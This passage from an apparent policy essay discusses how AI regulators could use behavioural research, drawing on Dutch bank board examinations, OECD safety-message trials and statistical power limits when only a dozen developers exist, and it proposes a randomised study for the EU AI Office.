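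Research can also find cheap ways to improve compliance. Tregebov and Kirkpatrick, of the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, describe a trial by Australia's Fair Work Ombudsman, which enforces labour law. After auditing small businesses, the Ombudsman sent them reports with prominent key messages, prompts to plan corrections and information about what other businesses do. Later non-compliance fell by over 40%. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, postcards to homeowners who had broken the property code cut further violations by about 9%. The consultancy sells this kind of work and has an incentive to publicise its successes, but Tregebov and Kirkpatrick accept that inspections and penalties are essential.

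A stronger argument for research on AI developers is that, without it, a regulator may try to influence the wrong person. If the chief executive sets the launch date, a warning to the compliance department may not change it. Training engineers won't help either if they already know that the tests are unfinished but can't delay the launch. Each developer divides these powers differently, and its published framework may not show whose view prevails when staff disagree.

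### Why inspectors may be a better use of the money

AI regulators mainly lack legal powers and access, but they also need research on how to use those powers, because powers achieve little when used badly. Gujarat's extra inspections, for example, did little because ordinary violations rarely led to a serious penalty. A sceptic could argue that regulators should copy American workplace inspections without further study, since those inspections are backed by fines and already prevent injuries. Some questions also need no behavioural research, and New York's agency only needed to ask employers whether they used hiring software.

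Research can also cause delay. A developer that dislikes a rule can call for a study of it, and by the time a two-year trial ends, the AI models it covered may no longer be in use. A regulator can avoid most of this by applying the rule to everyone at once and varying only the enforcement, such as which records it checks first.

The hardest objection to answer is that findings about individuals may not hold for companies. In its work on safety in energy firms, the OECD assumes that regulators can influence organisations through the individuals within them. A well-designed form may get an engineer to document a test, but it won't get a company to give up $50 million by postponing a launch. The company can also overrule or replace an employee who responds to the regulator's message.

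Defenders of research can answer that a handful of executives make the most important decisions at a frontier developer, so how they decide matters a great deal. This is a good reason to study real decisions inside companies, but a much weaker reason to test the wording of letters on volunteers.

### Psychologists in Dutch boardrooms

Since 2010, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, has studied how the firms it supervises make decisions. The financial crisis had convinced it that checking banks' figures was not enough. It hired organisational psychologists, change-management specialists, and lawyers with banking experience.

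*Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Dutch central bank (DNB) examines a bank's board. The examination team reads the bank's documents and picks one important decision, such as buying another firm or launching a product. Board members assess themselves in a survey, and the team interviews each of them, surveys other employees and watches a board meeting. Colleagues who took no part in the examination and officials from the Dutch financial markets regulator then challenge the team's conclusions. Finally, the team confronts the board with its findings. If the board will not recognise a serious risk, DNB tells it what to do and expects quick action.

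By 2015 DNB had completed 54 examinations of banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices. It found problems that a capital requirement would not reveal: chief executives whom nobody dared to contradict, boards that made decisions informally and bypassed their own procedures, and directors who paid little attention to how they behaved as a group.

DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) reviews examinations of 19 banks since 2015. Most of the banks had tried to improve how they made decisions, for example by sharing information earlier and recording the views of risk staff. At half of them, senior managers still used quick fixes without investigating the causes of a problem. One bank had put risk management high on its agenda, but its leaders gave attention only to commercial successes, not to business that staff had blocked as too risky. Employees concluded that sales mattered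 more. An AI developer could give its staff the same impression if it celebrated launches but did not recognise testers who stopped a launch.

These improvements don't show that the programme worked. DNB usually examined banks it was already worried about, and banks in trouble often improve anyway. Public expectations of banks also rose over the period, and DNB was reviewing its own work. Conley and colleagues, who are independent of DNB, interviewed 25 supervisors, bankers and advisers. They heard mostly favourable opinions of the programme but concluded that its tangible effect "remains unproven".

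Their interviews also revealed some practical problems. One chief executive said his board settled its disagreements before the meeting DNB was to observe, because he thought the observers would misread them. An adviser said some of his clients postponed sensitive topics. Other bankers thought nobody could keep up an act for long, and one said his colleagues forgot about the observers after five minutes. Several people complained that DNB looked too little at staff below the top level, although middle managers do much to shape how a bank behaves. Some older directors also resented being judged by psychologists in their early thirties.

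Bankers disagreed about whether the programme had any force. DNB separately tests whether directors are fit for their posts, and many bankers believed a bad report on their behaviour would count against them in that test. DNB's staff denied any direct link and said they had never triggered a reassessment of a director. A lawyer who advises boards thought the programme had made supervisory boards ask tougher questions, but that almost none of this would have happened if directors had not feared for their jobs. If the lawyer is right, DNB's psychologists depended on a sanction much as the nuclear industry's evaluators did.

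The programme also requires a lot of staff for a small regulator. The Australian finance institute FINSIA reports that a team of 13 experts carried out about 100 assessments in eight years, or roughly one per expert per year. A team that size could examine a dozen frontier developers a year, but it would be about a third as large as the 40-person staff who worked on AI safety at the EU's AI Office before it gained its enforcement powers. GRIP's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* describes methods that need fewer staff, including industry-wide surveys in Britain and self-assessments that Australia's banking regulator has required, but firms can manipulate these more easily.

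In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, even DNB's head of supervision, Steven Maijoor, is wary of making too much of culture. He says behaviour is what matters in the end, and that it depends on how a firm is governed. An AI regulator could follow his advice by setting culture aside and tracing one model's release from the first test result to the final approval. It could establish who saw each result, who could have stopped the release and whether anyone tried.

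### Safety messages for energy workers

The OECD tested a much cheaper measure, changing the wording and source of safety messages. It worked with energy regulators in Canada, Ireland, Mexico and Oman and published the full results in 2020. Its *Findings from experiments on fostering a culture of safety* covers two rounds of research.

In 2018, the OECD asked 855 people at regulators and energy companies to rate short safety scenarios about a new rule on protective equipment, a poor injury record, and a supervisor who asked a worker to do something unsafe. Respondents thought feedback on a firm's safety record would work best. They rated messages about what other workers do or approve of no higher than a neutral message, and thought safety messages from colleagues would work less well than those from managers or regulators. However, the OECD measured only opinions about what would work, and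 did not assign people to treatment and control groups.

The second round was a proper experiment, but still a hypothetical one. The OECD emailed about 3,000 Irish electrical contractors and gas installers, and 296 took part. Staff of the regulator and of the bodies that inspect the trades also took part. The contractors and installers each saw one of three inspection reports, chosen at random, and then estimated how many faults they and others in their trade would fix in time. One was the existing report, another listed common faults first, and the third also asked the reader to plan when to fix each fault. Other parts of the experiment varied the notice that follows an inspection and the sender of a safety message.

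None of the changes had an overall effect on what people expected to do. There were differences in some subgroups:

| Change | Group affected | Difference in expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Common faults first, plus a prompt to plan | Gas installers in firms | Others would fix 16 points more of the faults |
| Personalised notice | Gas installers working alone | They would fix 14 points fewer of the faults themselves |
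| Safety advice from a fellow installer, not the regulator | Gas installers in firms | Others would be 22 points more likely to follow it |

These differences may well be due to chance. The OECD's tables contain 64 subgroup comparisons for the reports, notices and messages, and four were significant at the usual 5% threshold. About three would look significant even if nothing had any effect. The finding that fellow installers made good messengers also contradicts the first round, in which colleagues came last.

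People's accounts of their own behaviour were not very reliable either. Respondents rated their safety behaviour at 4.5 out of 5 on average, although 29% of the contractors and installers said their latest inspection had found at least one fault. They also guessed that about a third of electrical and gas work was done illegally, and the people doing that work are unlikely to answer a regulator's survey.

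The OECD's *Behavioural Insights and Organisations*, which reports these experiments, claims that behavioural methods have clear value for regulators. The Irish results do not support that claim, but they do support the report's warning that regulators must retest findings in each new setting. The OECD recommends trying the new forms on gas installers and measuring what the installers actually do.

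Letters comparing people's actual behaviour with that of their peers have worked in other fields. The OECD cites an Australian trial in which officials wrote to doctors who prescribed unusually many antibiotics, telling them that most other practices prescribed fewer. Prescriptions fell by about 126,000 over six months. But when households learned how their energy use compared with their neighbours', those that already used less than average began to use more. A regulator that sends every AI developer its safety ranking could likewise encourage the highest-ranked developers to relax, so it may do better to write only to those ranked low.

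### Experiments on people who write software

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) studied people whose work is closer to that of AI developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 11 ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. The instruction made no observable difference to their decisions. A sample this small could miss a modest effect, and nobody's job depended on the answers. But if a code doesn't influence developers even when a researcher has just told them to consider it, a regulator shouldn't expect much from sending one to a busy product team.

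Prompts built into the work may do better. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat and colleagues, 2023) examined published "model cards", short documents that describe an AI model's purpose, performance and risks, and found that developers often left out much of the expected information. The researchers therefore built a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in the card while they develop the model, and a laboratory study suggested that it could improve documentation. However, writing a better description costs a company very little, and the experiment can't show whether a prompt would persuade anyone to postpone a release.

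Deng and colleagues' review found that such experiments are rare. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how a frontier developer responds to a regulator's rule or check.

Government bodies have hired some social scientists, but often to work on questions other than how companies react to regulators. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Challenges of Regulating AI and the Role of Behavioral Science* (2024), Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, says that her leadership team includes an anthropologist. The discussion was mostly about how AI affects its users.

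### Why a dozen firms are too few for an ordinary trial

Suppose a regulator chose six of twelve developers at random, applied a new rule to them and compared their safety scores with those of the other six. The smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect is about

(2.23 + 0.88) × √(2 ÷ 6) ≈ 1.8 standard deviations

The 2.23 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.88 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Both numbers come from standard statistical tables for a trial with twelve firms.

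When Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, the standard deviation was about 20 percentage points. To produce an effect this large, the rule would have to raise a company's score by about 36 points. That would take an average company from 53% to 89%, higher than any company in the study scored.

| Firms in each group | Smallest effect the trial would reliably detect | On Wang and colleagues' scale |
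|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 standard deviations | 36 points |
| 20 | 0.9 | 18 points |
| 100 | 0.4 | 8 points |
| 360 | 0.2 | 4 points |

Gujarat's audit reform reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a worthwhile improvement. A simple trial on twelve developers would almost certainly miss an effect of that size, and an industry lobbyist could then say that the rule "had no significant effect".

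Measuring each firm before the trial helps if scores are stable. If firms' earlier and later scores correlate at 0.9, adjusting for the earlier scores would reduce the smallest detectable effect from 36 points to about 16. Sixteen points is still a large effect, and scores may be much less stable in an industry that changes this quickly.

### Methods that suit a small industry

Interviews with decision-makers don't need a large sample, because their purpose is to find out how each company works. The interviewer should ask about a particular release rather than general principles, then check the answers against emails, test reports and minutes. Executives may still present their decisions as more careful than they were, so the regulator should also interview people who argued for a different decision.

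Scenario experiments study employees, who far outnumber the companies. A researcher might ask 300 engineers and managers what they would do if a test were unfinished five days before launch, and tell a random half that a regulator would later inspect the test records. A sample of this size would detect an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The experiment would measure what staff expect to do, which could differ a good deal from what the company does, so it is more useful for discarding weak ideas than for choosing a policy.

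A regulator can also introduce a practice in stages. For example, it could divide twelve developers into four groups of three and introduce a new kind of review to one group at a time, in random order. Researchers would then compare each developer with its own past and with developers still waiting. This suits reviews and reporting forms, but not a rule that delays releases, because the developers that went first would lose business to the others. Developers may also prepare before their turn, which would make the review look less effective than it was.

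Randomly choosing what to inspect within each developer is often better than randomly choosing developers. Suppose twelve developers have each made 20 specific safety promises. If the regulator checks a random 60 of the 240 promises and finds 12 broken, it can estimate that the developers broke about 20% of all their promises, give or take nine percentage points. Inspections that follow complaints or press reports cannot provide this estimate, because they concentrate on the worst cases.

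Finally, researchers can score companies' published documents before and after a rule takes effect. They should fix the questions and the scoring method in advance, or they may be tempted to pick the questions on which companies improved. Two people should score each document without knowing its date. An outside body could keep some of the questions secret until the scoring is finished, so that companies can't tailor their documents to them.

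### A study the AI Office could run now

The EU's AI Office could test whether it matters who inside a company has to answer its questions. It has already asked developers what they do with the recommendations of outside evaluators. Suppose ten developers have an average of 20 unresolved recommendations each, or 200 in total. The study would have five steps:

1. The office removes any urgent recommendation from the study and pursues it immediately with the company's leaders.
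2. Within each company, it randomly divides the rest into two equal groups.
3. For one group, it asks the compliance department for a written answer within 90 days. For the other, it sets the same deadline but asks the executive who approves releases to sign the answer.
4. After 90 days, the evaluator who made each recommendation checks whether the company has carried it out, without knowing which group it was in.
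5. The office compares the share carried out in the two groups.

Every company appears in both groups, so differences between companies cannot explain the result. With 100 recommendations in each group, the study would reliably detect an increase in the share carried out from about 50% to 70%.

The office should decide beforehand what it will do with the answer. If the executive's signature raises the share by at least 14 points, roughly the smallest difference that chance would not easily explain, the office would require that signature on all its safety questions. If the difference is smaller, it would leave the answers to compliance staff and save executives' time. If companies carry out fewer than half of the recommendations in both groups, the office would have good reason to stop adjusting its letters and start formal evaluations that could lead to fines.

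The study could mislead in two ways. Staff might neglect the compliance department's list to finish the executive's, which would exaggerate the benefit of a signature. Or the executive might order staff to deal with both lists, which would hide the benefit. The office could check for both problems by comparing the total number of recommendations carried out with the number in the previous 90 days. The study also would not measure whether the recommendations were any good.

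### Access, secrecy and capture

Researchers who rely on volunteers will probably miss the most troubled companies. Several bankers refused to speak to Conley and colleagues, who suspected that some had had bad experiences with DNB. At one large bank, the executive board discussed the request before the bank declined. An AI regulator should therefore use its legal powers to collect what data it can and let outside researchers analyse the data under strict conditions.

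Confidentiality is harder to guarantee with ten firms than with a thousand, because when there are so few, readers can often guess which company an anonymous example describes. The regulator could publish averages across companies and keep individual results private. But it should commit in advance to publishing the method and the overall result, even if the result is embarrassing. DNB, for example, let Conley and colleagues interview its staff but later refused permission to quote them.

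Employees need protection too, especially after the disputed dismissals at OpenAI. Researchers should not tell an employer what a particular person said. Before each interview, they should also explain that they can't promise complete secrecy, since they might learn of an immediate danger.

Researchers at a regulator who study companies closely may come to share those companies' views or hope to work for them. Mirea Raaijmakers, a psychologist who helped create DNB's programme, later became head of behavioural risk at ING, a large Dutch bank. Her move was not improper, but it shows that people with this expertise can go on to work in the industry. A waiting period before researchers may work for a company they have studied would reduce the temptation to favour a possible employer. A levy on all developers would pay for the research without making it depend on a single company.

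Companies may also cite research findings to resist further scrutiny. One banker told Conley and colleagues that DNB had found his bank's culture to be fine, so there was no reason to ask more questions. An AI developer could likewise cite a favourable study to resist an inspection. The regulator should make it a condition of any study that neither taking part nor doing well exempts a company from inspection.
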